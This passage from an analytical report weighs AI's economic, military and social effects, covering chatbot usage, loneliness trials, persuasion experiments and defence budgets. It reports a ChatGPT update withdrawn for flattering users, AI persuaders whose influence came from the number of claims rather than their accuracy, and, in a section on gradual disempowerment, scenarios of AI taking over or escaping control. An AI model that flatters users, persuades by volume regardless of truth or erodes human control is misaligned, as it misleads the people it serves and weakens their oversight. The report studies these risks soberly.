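The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the classic argument of this kind about an earlier technology in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new errors with each copy, so a star table or a map tended to get worse as it spread. Printers could send hundreds of nearly identical copies to different cities. Readers could discuss the same page, report mistakes, and buy a better edition a few years later. Eisenstein called this stability "typographical fixity" and thought it helped make modern science possible. The young astronomer Tycho Brahe could sit at home and compare rival tables of the planets, which earlier astronomers would have had to travel to see. She also thought that print helped turn Martin Luther's quarrel with the Church into a movement that the Church couldn't contain.

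Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) calls AI the biggest thing since the printing press. It holds that the secondary effects of printing, such as the Reformation, the spread of Renaissance ideas and the scientific method, mattered more than the press itself. Rulers noticed these effects early, and in 1515 Pope Leo X forbade anyone to publish a book without the Church's approval.

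Adrian Johns, also a historian, objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press alone did not make texts reliable. Early printed books were full of errors, and no two copies of Shakespeare's First Folio were identical. Pirates reprinted popular works carelessly, and readers often couldn't tell whether a book was what its title page claimed. Tycho set up a press and a paper mill on his island, where he could control the work. In Johns's account, readers came to trust print because people spent generations making it trustworthy. For example, London's guild of printers and booksellers policed the trade, and authors learned which printers they could rely on.

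If Johns is right, nobody can work out the social effects of chatbots from the technology alone, because they will depend on what AI companies, schools and courts do and on what habits users pick up. That makes the effects harder to predict, though not necessarily smaller. Eisenstein was also more careful than people who borrow her argument. She stressed that the press was *an* agent of change, not the only one, and she offered no way to weigh it against gunpowder or the Atlantic trade. Her book supports the claim that a communication technology can have enormous effects, but it doesn't show that the press's effects were the largest of their time.

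### Shared stories and stored knowledge

In *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Noah Harari, who writes popular history, argues more broadly that millions of strangers can cooperate because they believe the same stories about gods, nations, laws and money. A banknote buys bread only because the baker expects others to accept it. These stories don't have to be true to hold people together, and a better way of spreading information can spread delusion as easily as knowledge. Harari's main example is *The Hammer of the Witches*, a fifteenth-century guide to finding and punishing witches. Print helped it spread ideas behind a persecution that killed tens of thousands of people.

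Harari thinks AI differs from every earlier medium because it can write stories as well as copy them. A printing press could copy the Bible but could not add a chapter or explain a verse. He is especially worried about chatbots that win someone's affection and then use it to change that person's opinions or votes.

This theory explains too much to be useful for ranking. If money and nations are stories, then almost everything people do in groups counts as a story, including most of economics and war. It gives no way to tell when a change of story will matter more than a change in what a country can build. People have to believe in banknotes to pay an electrician with them, but wiring the house still takes the electrician's work. Harari doesn't rank the three kinds of effect either, and he also writes at length about surveillance by dictators and the possibility that the world will split into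 rival digital empires.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans disagree with Harari about what AI is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they argue that language models are better understood as a way to condense what huge numbers of people have written, so that others can use it, than as intelligent agents. In this respect a model is like a library, or a market price, which sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know. A bureaucracy does something similar when it reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes on a form. Leaving out detail makes all of these useful, but it can also make them harmful.

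Farrell and his co-authors expect AI to matter the way print, markets and bureaucracies did, and think societies will need new institutions to manage it, as print needed editors. Their argument makes it more plausible that AI could reorganise a society without becoming superintelligent. But this doesn't show that social effects will matter most. Markets are one of their main examples of a social technology, so their category includes much of what this report counts as economic.

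### How people use chatbots

The best evidence on how people use chatbots comes from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts without any human reading them. By July 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, equal to about a tenth of the world's adults, and they sent 18 billion messages a week. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier.

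Not all of those 73% are evidence of social effects. Someone who asks for a recipe or a training plan is doing unpaid work for herself, which Chatterji and colleagues treat as production that GDP leaves out. The uses closest to social effects made up very little of the total, with only 1.9% of messages concerning relationships or personal reflection and 0.4% concerning games and role play. This contradicts a widely repeated claim by the writer Marc Zao-Sanders that therapy and companionship had become the most common use of generative AI. He had collected examples from online forums and articles, where people are more likely to describe getting help with a divorce than with a spreadsheet.

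The shift towards personal use has continued. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports a steady decline in work-related messages on consumer accounts from July 2024 to December 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* reported that the balance between work and other uses was still following past trends. Some of the apparent decline may come from people moving their work to employer-paid accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes those accounts and the company's coding tool, and warns that its figures probably understate business use. Users also send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

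Even if only 1.9% of messages concern relationships or personal reflection, a few people's lives could still revolve around a chatbot. The figures for July 2025 work out at about 26 messages per user per week, so a thousand users would send nearly 26,000, including about 490 on these subjects. If everyone sent an equal number of those 490, each person would send about one every two weeks, and little would have changed in anybody's life. But ten people could also send all of them, at about seven a day each. Across 700 million users, the same proportion would be 7 million people who discuss their private lives with ChatGPT every day.

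Emotional use of ChatGPT seems to be concentrated among a small share of users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as pet names or requests for support. They then studied about 6,000 English-speaking users who were among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Among the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few users they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Because the sample was made up of unusually heavy users, we can't use it to estimate how many such people there are in the world.

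The ChatGPT figures also leave out products designed for companionship, such as Replika and Character.AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 20,000 queries a second for Character.AI. That would be about 1.7 billion a day, compared with some 50 million messages a day about relationships on ChatGPT in June 2025. A query may not be the same as a message, and many Character.AI users are playing games with fictional characters. Still, measuring AI companionship by ChatGPT's 1.9% probably misses most of it. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations and users who said they were under 18 from the ChatGPT data.

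People can also come to trust a chatbot without treating it as a friend. In about 49% of ChatGPT messages, users ask for information or advice to help with a decision. If AI changes whom people believe, it may do so mostly through these routine questions, which a classifier would not flag as emotional.

### Loneliness and companionship

Usage data can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots, so Fang and colleagues, of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a 28-day trial in which 981 adults had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also told some to discuss personal subjects and others impersonal ones, and let the rest choose.

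By the end, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less with other people. Both changes were tiny, with coefficients of −0.02 on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 0 to 5 for socialising. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could have produced either result.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 0.03 for loneliness. Critics of chatbots usually quote this finding, but it is only a correlation, because Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to a kind of chatbot and let them decide how much to use it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second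 week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier because of the breakup.

Even the comparison between text and voice is hard to interpret. For a given amount of use, people with either voice were a little less lonely than people with text (by 0.03 to 0.04) and less dependent (by 0.07 to 0.11). But people with a voice also talked for longer, between 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If a voice leads people to talk for longer, holding time constant removes part of its effect. Phang and colleagues also report that 2,539 people joined the trial, so more than 60% did not finish it, and those who left may have reacted differently from those who stayed.

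Trials that compare chatbots with something else are more useful for judging cause and effect. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants used a chatbot daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session. They were also significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. On the other three days, the standardised effects were smaller, at 0.11 to 0.14. (A standardised effect is the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals vary, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small.) The chatbot helped more than participants had expected.

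In a longer test, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked some people to chat with Replika for three weeks and others to play word games. The Replika users' social health and relationships did not change significantly compared with the word-game players'. But the trial had only 183 participants. With groups of about 90, researchers would miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations more often than not, so they could easily have missed one of 0.1 or 0.2 here.

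Other evidence points towards harm over longer periods. The main finding of *Living with AI Companions* (2026) is that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction. Critics fear this pattern, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. However, the link may not be causal, because people already withdrawing from their friends may both use a companion more and feel worse later.

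A chatbot can relieve loneliness briefly and still do lasting harm, just as a painkiller can ease toothache every evening while the patient puts off seeing a dentist. Whether it does harm depends on what it replaces. A widower with no visitors may talk to a chatbot instead of watching television, while a student who stays in her room to chat may miss out on making friends. Fang and colleagues cite estimates that loneliness affects about a third of people in industrialised countries and that chronic loneliness is associated with a nearly 30% higher risk of death. If chatbots relieved even a small part of that loneliness, social effects could deserve a high rank because of their benefits.

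None of these trials has found an effect large enough to transform a society, but they are badly suited to finding one. Participants were adults, mostly with no history of using companion chatbots, who talked to one for a few minutes a day, and the longest randomised trial lasted four weeks. The trials also changed individuals' habits while their friends carried on as before. If every pupil in a school took their troubles to a chatbot, a boy who would rather talk to a friend might find that nobody wanted to listen or had learned how. A trial that gives chatbots to scattered individuals can't detect this kind of effect. That limitation is a good reason to keep an open mind about the long run, but it also lets people who believe in large social effects explain away every small result.

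Most of LEAP's experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, a more pessimistic view than the trial results suggest. That may be because they are thinking about twenty years of use rather than four weeks.

### Skills that people stop practising

People could also lose skills by letting AI do their thinking for them. This report counts a lost skill as a social effect, though the bad work that follows may have economic costs. The best experiment on this is reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed as a tutor, or only their books and notes.

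The ordinary chatbot, which students could ask for answers, raised their marks on the mathematics practice problems by 48%. When the researchers took it away and set an exam, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor used the same underlying model, with instructions to give hints and hold back the answers. Its users did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam.

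Skilled adults may lose ability too. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered doctors at four Polish clinics who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics had introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. A fall of six percentage points in a few months is alarming, but the study was not randomised. The number of examinations had also risen, so doctors might have missed more growths because they were tired.

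Both results concern particular tasks, so they don't show that AI makes people worse at thinking in general. People have also given up skills before without much regret. Few accountants today could add a long column of figures as quickly as a Victorian clerk. The loss matters more when people need the old skill to notice that the machine is wrong, as the Polish doctors do.

The difference between the two Turkish chatbots supports Johns's view that the effects of a medium depend on how people build and use it. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well companies are building chatbots. They ran 48,540 conversations between ten leading AI models and simulated users, and had another model judge the results. The models showed the desired behaviour, such as guiding a student through a problem, in 68.7% of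 tests, but avoided harmful behaviour, such as simply doing the student's task, in only 53.1%. Because the users were simulated, the figures don't show how the models affect people, but they do suggest that safer design was not yet the norm.

### Persuasion

The strongest experimental results for the social case concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated the policy again. They were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The researchers measured each group's change against that of people who had chatted with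 an AI about a neutral subject.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the subjects, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them tried again after eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

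| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

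AI was more persuasive than every human group, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who reliably outperformed it. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

AI was probably more persuasive than the coached debaters because it made more factual claims. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers forced AI to write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

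AI also did better when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. The firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, so the canvassers knew the subject well, but they were used to talking to people in person rather than typing.

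Most of the change in people's opinions did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donations had no detectable effect after four and a half months. An effect that lasts this long after a 14-minute chat is impressive by the standards of political persuasion, but the effect that remained was small.

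The effect is smaller still when averaged over a country. If a campaign got one voter in ten to have such a conversation, and nobody else changed their mind, average opinion would shift by about 0.2 points several months later. Getting that many people to take part would be hard, since participants in these experiments were paid to spend 15 minutes on a policy they hadn't asked about. The other side could use AI too, which might cancel out much of the effect. A canvasser who is also a neighbour may be more persuasive than any stranger, but the experiments didn't test this.

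So AI's lead over world-champion debaters is weak evidence that it will change what whole societies believe. The better argument for large effects is that people use chatbots repeatedly and companies control what the chatbots say. Hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots questions every week, and most are not on guard against persuasion because nobody is openly campaigning. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the best models, their makers can still decide which positions the models will argue for. An AI company that changed how its chatbot answered questions about immigration could reach more people in a week than a political party does in a year. The effect of one conversation might fade, as it did in the experiment, but the same users would be back with another question the next day. Nobody has yet measured whether those small effects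 add up over years or level off after the first few conversations.

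## The case against ranking the three separately

Each argument for putting economic, military or social effects first also relies on the other kinds of effect. Industrial output funds armies, a country that loses a war can end up with a new constitution, and a false belief about a rival can start a war. If each kind of effect causes the others, it may make little sense to ask which matters most. A separate objection is that the three categories leave out two issues that could matter more than any of them, whether people stay in control of AI and whether a small group uses it to control everyone else.

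### Mann's four sources of power

In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the third volume of his history of power, the sociologist Michael Mann (2012) argues that understanding modern societies requires roughly equal attention to four sources of power. Ideological power comes from people's need for ultimate meaning, and churches and political movements have a lot of it. Economic power comes from the need to extract, make, distribute and consume things. Military power comes from organised violence, and political power from control of the state. *Michael Mann on power* (2013), a summary of his work, describes the four as largely independent sets of institutions. An army can turn against its government, for example, as in a coup. Domestic surveillance, which is neither quite military nor quite social, would count as political power in Mann's scheme.

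Mann thinks one source of power can be primary in a particular period, but he sees no order that holds across history. Who Rules America?, a website that uses his framework, compares power to energy, which changes from one form to another, none more basic than the rest. Money can buy political influence, a religious movement can raise an army, and an army can seize a government. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can calculate how much heat a given amount of motion produces, while nobody knows how much advertising it takes to win a Senate seat.

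According to the same website, economic power predominates in the United States today, so one can accept Mann's account and still rank the kinds of power for one place and time. A ranking of AI's effects up to 2100 is limited in the same way. Mann's view rules out the claim that any one of economics, war or ideas always matters most, but one of them could still matter most in this century.

Mann's framework doesn't help much with finding out which source of power matters most, either. The historian Anders Stephanson points out in New Left Review that Mann could just as well have listed military power first. If the four sources are equal in principle, the framework can fit almost any history, and only the details of particular cases can show which source mattered more.

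### How one effect turns into another

Economic growth can pay for weapons, but a government has to decide to buy them. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the American defence budget comes to 3.22% of GDP, and the president wants NATO allies to spend 5%. If the United States also spent 5%, its military spending would rise by 55% without any economic growth. If the share stayed at 3.22%, an extra percentage point of growth a year from now to 2050 would leave military spending only about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. So how much AI's wealth enlarges armies depends heavily on how threatened people feel.

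Military spending can also create industries. Bego (2026) traces semiconductors, GPS and the internet to Cold War military contracts in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House. AI runs on descendants of those chips, so some of its economic effects have military origins. Civilian buyers would probably have paid for microchips eventually, in which case the contracts mostly made them arrive sooner.

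Since the Cold War, technology has more often passed from private companies to armies than the other way round. The Chinese company DJI had over 90% of the world's consumer drone market in 2024, according to *When stars align* (2025), a brief from the European Union Institute for Security Studies. Hobbyists and film-makers paid for much of the development of DJI's drones, which both sides have flown in the war in Ukraine.

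Job losses can change politics. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated in 2018 that Donald Trump gained more votes in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 if robot use had not grown in the years before the election. The estimate is uncertain because researchers can only partly separate the effects of robots from those of other troubles in factory towns. But fewer than 80,000 votes decided those three states, so the estimate does show how a modest economic effect could change who governs when an election is close.

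*Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and culture, starts the chain with beliefs. People's values shape how they vote, their votes shape how governments regulate the economy, and lax regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which changes people's values again. The paper treats this as already under way, arguing that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. But the work it cites for this dates from 2014, and later experiments are less clear. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months around the 2020 election. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. The trial couldn't test the effect of a whole society using such algorithms for ten years, but it gives reason to doubt that this link is as strong as the paper assumes.

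### Counting each effect once

Double counting happens when someone adds up the steps in a causal chain as if each were a separate effect. Suppose AI adds $100 billion to a country's GDP, and the government spends $3 billion of that on missiles. GDP includes government purchases, so an analyst who lists a $100 billion economic effect and a $3 billion military effect has counted the missiles twice. If the army fires the missiles, the resulting deaths are a new military effect. An analyst who also adds those deaths to the economic total, because growth paid for the missiles, counts the deaths twice.

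Deciding whether to rank outcomes or causes avoids counting the same deaths twice. A ranking of outcomes counts the deaths under war and ignores who paid for the war. A ranking of causes can trace them back to economic growth, but must then subtract them from the military total. Both rankings are legitimate, and they can give different results. People who argue that economic effects matter most tend to switch to causes when they discuss war, and people who argue for social effects tend to do so on almost every subject.

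An analyst can estimate how much of an effect came through another channel by holding that channel fixed and working out what would still have happened. Suppose a country's military strength equals its defence budget multiplied by what each dollar buys. AI makes the economy, and so the budget, 25% larger, and increases what each dollar buys by 20%. Strength rises by 50%, since 1.25 × 1.20 = 1.5. With the old budget, it would have risen by 20%, which is AI's direct military effect. With the new budget but no change in what each dollar buys, it would have risen by 25%, which is the effect through the economy. These add up to 45%, and the other 5 percentage points exist only because both changes happened together.

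That leftover is a tenth of the total, small enough to ignore. But suppose AI made the budget five times as large and each dollar four times as effective. Strength would be 20 times what it was, an increase of 1,900%. The larger budget alone would account for 400 percentage points of this and the better weapons alone for 300. The remaining 1,200, nearly two-thirds of the increase, would come from the two together, and no calculation could divide it fairly between economic and military effects.

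So the objection that the effects are too entangled to rank is weak if AI changes the world about as much as the computer did, but strong if AI changes it as much as Aschenbrenner expects. The real case is also harder than the example, because nobody can observe a country that got AI's weapons without AI's growth, and because defence budgets respond to what rivals build.

### What the three headings leave out

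Loss of control means AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Concentration of power means a few people gain lasting command over everyone else. Neither fits well under the economy, war or social life. An AI system could take over a country's government without violence and while GDP kept rising, and it would not be a state or an armed group in the usual sense. Specialists take these outcomes seriously. In the Delphi study, they rated power centralization almost equal in severity to weapons and cyberattacks.

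Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control slowly, without any AI system plotting to take it. Most writing about loss of control instead describes a sudden takeover by AI systems that have hidden their intentions. The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present. They think this is partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because all three have always needed people to function, and AI could end that need.

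About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and around 70% is consumer spending. Firms therefore need people as workers and customers. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, a firm that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. Wages would shrink, households would have a smaller share of the money, and firms would have less reason to make what households want. In a mild version, people would still get richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In a severe one, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people would struggle to afford food even though the economy was booming.

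Culture has depended on people too. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited how harmful a lasting creed could be. AI systems that write, choose and spread ideas could keep such a creed going without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into an unstable and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became part of the training text for later models. Even another company's model, Meta's Llama 3.1, would take on the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the character survived partly because it was easy for machines to copy.

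States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Tilly used this need to explain how states grew in Europe. Governments that live on oil money need their citizens' work less and often listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues think that a government living on taxes from AI companies would be similar. It could also replace its police and soldiers with machines. Rulers know that human soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot at a crowd.

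The oil comparison supports the argument less than it seems to. Norway was already a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. So institutions that a country built while it needed its citizens can outlast that need, at least for half a century.

The part of the argument most relevant to ranking is that solving one problem can make others worse, which someone who studied the economy, culture and the state one at a time might miss. If people lose their wages, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If AI floods a country with manipulative content, the government can regulate it, but this gives officials more control over what people read.

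*Gradual Disempowerment* describes an end state in which people have hardly any role. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests an earlier stage, in which people working alone compete with teams of one person and an AI assistant. If the person mostly accepts what the assistant proposes, and the team still beats people working alone, then a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody in particular chose.

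### What the critics say

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* has a gap between lost wages and lost control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its writer calls "very rough", points out that if workers stop earning, the income goes to the machines' owners, who are also people. They could have AI systems invest the money for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax those wages. People with money would also remain the audience for culture, so a creed that harmed them would attract few followers.

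The notes then discuss how the process could disempower the people at the top. The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would be a small group with excellent advice and strong reasons to keep their power. Competition would have to be fierce to make them all give it up. According to the notes, the convincing versions of the argument either end with a small human elite in charge or rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue the goals people intended. The notes give one person's guess that all humans losing power even though engineers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

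These objections are strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but most people would still be in much the position Kulveit and colleagues describe. A former bus driver with no shares would lose his influence whether it went to AI systems or to forty billionaires. Ownership is also less secure than the critique assumes, because it depends on courts and police. Someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has no wage to fall back on, as a worker who loses their savings would.

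People can also own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. English kings knew they were losing that control, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded. If today's powerful people defended their position as hard as the Stuarts did, the change would not be gradual or quiet.

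Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this point. He objects that gradual scenarios show every feedback loop making matters worse and society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies have strikes, mass movements, bans and changes of government. He adds that people respond to what they believe is coming. Just as a solvent bank can fail because its customers think it is about to, the expected arrival of very powerful AI could cause more upheaval than the AI itself. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

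Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to win over politicians and the public, and countries that hold back to lose out to their competitors. These are reasons resistance might fail, but nobody has shown that it would. If Jedlička is right, social effects could be very important early on, because public reaction would help determine how large the economic and military effects become.

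Any ranking should therefore include loss of control and concentration of power as separate items. Comparing only economic, military and social effects is still useful, just as a list of the deadliest diseases is useful even though it leaves out wars. But if economic effects come first in that comparison, this shows only that they rank above the other two. Someone who thinks there is a substantial chance of losing control to AI by 2100 should probably rank that above all three.

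### Which force steers AI

Asking what matters most can also mean asking which force does most to shape AI itself, and budgets offer one way to compare them. The fairest comparison is between spending on the same thing, such as computing infrastructure for AI. The large American technology companies spent at least $300 billion on it in 2025, and Bego cites projections of about $700 billion for 2026. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress for $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in fiscal year 2027, about 4% of the companies' projected 2026 spending.

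| Spending | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American technology companies, AI infrastructure | about $700 billion | 2026 | Projection |
| Pentagon, AI supercomputing | $29.5 billion | Fiscal year 2027 | Request |
| Pentagon, drones and defences against them | over $74 billion | Fiscal year 2027 | Request |

The drone figure is three times the previous year's level (Edwards, 2026, *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*). Adding all of it to the supercomputing request would bring the Pentagon to about 15% of the companies' total, but would overstate its AI spending, since a drone is much more than its software. Congress may not approve these sums either. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers were pushing back on how the Pentagon would spend its money. Some of the companies'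 spending will also go on computing that has little to do with AI, but not nearly enough to bring their AI spending down to the Pentagon's level.

Consumer demand is harder to compare, because consumers buy subscriptions and don't build data centres, so it is easier to look at a single company's income. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was taking in about $13 billion a year, roughly 70% of it, or about $9 billion, from people paying for ChatGPT. OpenAI and several of its competitors signed Pentagon contracts that year worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's consumers were therefore paying it around 45 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. The company has grown quickly since, so this ratio is best applied only to 2025.

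Consumer demand and commercial investment overlap, so adding them together would again be double counting. Companies build data centres because they expect people and businesses to pay for what runs in them, but for now they are spending well ahead of that income. Bego cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that the main AI companies would need about $800 billion more by 2028 to recoup their investments. AI's direction therefore depends more on investors' guesses about future customers than on customers themselves.

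In China, by contrast, the government provided about $56 billion of the estimated $98 billion that went into AI in 2025. Not all of that money has a military purpose, but the Chinese government clearly has more direct influence over AI through its spending than the US government does.

### Chatham House on defence money

Bego argues that military and security spending could change the direction of AI over the next few years, though she doesn't claim that it already has. She says the military part of the market "remains small" and can't offset what companies spend on AI in general.

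In her account, defence spending could give smaller countries a start. Governments are reliable customers, and a cluster of military start-ups attracts engineers and investors who later turn to other things. Israel, where many technology workers have served in the army, ranks seventh in the world in AI by one index, although its economy is the 29th largest. Its universities and venture capital funds deserve some of the credit. Ukraine hopes to benefit similarly by selling what it has learned about drones.

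Defence could also become more important if investors lost confidence in AI companies. The companies would then need other customers, and governments might rescue them as too important to national security to fail. Or buyers could switch to cheaper models that anyone can download, which would help China and countries with less money. Either outcome would change what companies build, even if the Pentagon still spent less on AI than Microsoft.

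Investment is moving in this direction. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. The European part of the argument is less convincing. The EUISS finds that European spending on defence research is not keeping pace with spending on equipment, and buying more tanks of an existing model does little for a country's AI industry. Britain's fund for technologies with both civilian and military uses will get an extra £330 million between 2025 and 2029 (Phenomenal World, 2026), which is less than a thousandth of what the American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

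### Steering without spending

Governments can also steer AI with rules, which cost them very little. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, keeping it within American export limits. In April 2025 the American government required a licence for it anyway, which halted sales, and in July it changed its mind. Security concerns thus affected both the chip's design and who could buy it. Such controls can backfire in the long run. Bego thinks cutting a country off from a technology mainly encourages it to develop its own, as China is trying to do with chips.

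Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the American military, and its dispute with the Pentagon was over what the military could do with them. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could bar government agencies and their contractors from working with it. Bego treats the case as a warning to other companies about what can happen if they refuse. The case also shows that a company can refuse, at least when most of its income comes from elsewhere.

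Staff protests evidently have less influence over technology companies' military work than they did. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google then limited its part in the programme. By 2026 several large American technology companies were taking part openly, and the Pentagon had launched a platform to give its 3 million staff access to commercial chatbots.

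Users and their families have had more success in changing consumer products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. That October, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Parents had sued the company, blaming its chatbots for harm to their children, including the death of a 14-year-old boy. Teenagers had been some of its keenest users, so public concern overrode consumer demand in this case.

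## What earlier technologies show about early rankings

Budgets and usage figures show who pays for AI now and how people use it, but they may be a poor guide to which effects will be largest later. A careful observer relying on similar figures in the mid-1950s would have expected computers to matter mainly in war.

### IBM's customers in 1955

In Future Perfect's *We've been wrong about new technology before. Are we wrong about AI?* (2025), Dylan Matthews of Vox imagines an IBM researcher in 1956 who has to report what customers use the company's computers for. IBM was then the leading maker of punched-card machines, which businesses used for their accounts and records, and it had only recently started to build computers. Its biggest computer customer was the US Air Force, which was paying for SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of computers that would track aircraft by radar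 and send fighters to meet Soviet bombers. The researcher looks at the previous year's revenue and concludes that computers are for the military.

The table shows how quickly that conclusion went out of date. Matthews took the figures from Emerson Pugh's *Building IBM*, a history by an IBM veteran.

| Year | IBM's revenue from business computers compared with military work |
|---|---|
| 1955 | $12 million, against $47 million from SAGE and $35 million from other military projects |
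| 1958 | About equal to SAGE |
| 1959 | About equal to all military work |
| 1963 | Far larger than all military work, and more than half of IBM's total US revenue |

Estimates of SAGE's share vary. IBM says on its website that SAGE brought in 80% of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, but SAGE is only half of Pugh's total for 1955. IBM may have included its other military work. *Historical Narrative The 1950s* (Mancke, Fisher and McKie, 1980), written for IBM's defence in an antitrust case, attributes more than half of the company's domestic computer revenue in that decade to SAGE and the B-52 bomber programme. In all of these accounts, the military was well ahead at the start.

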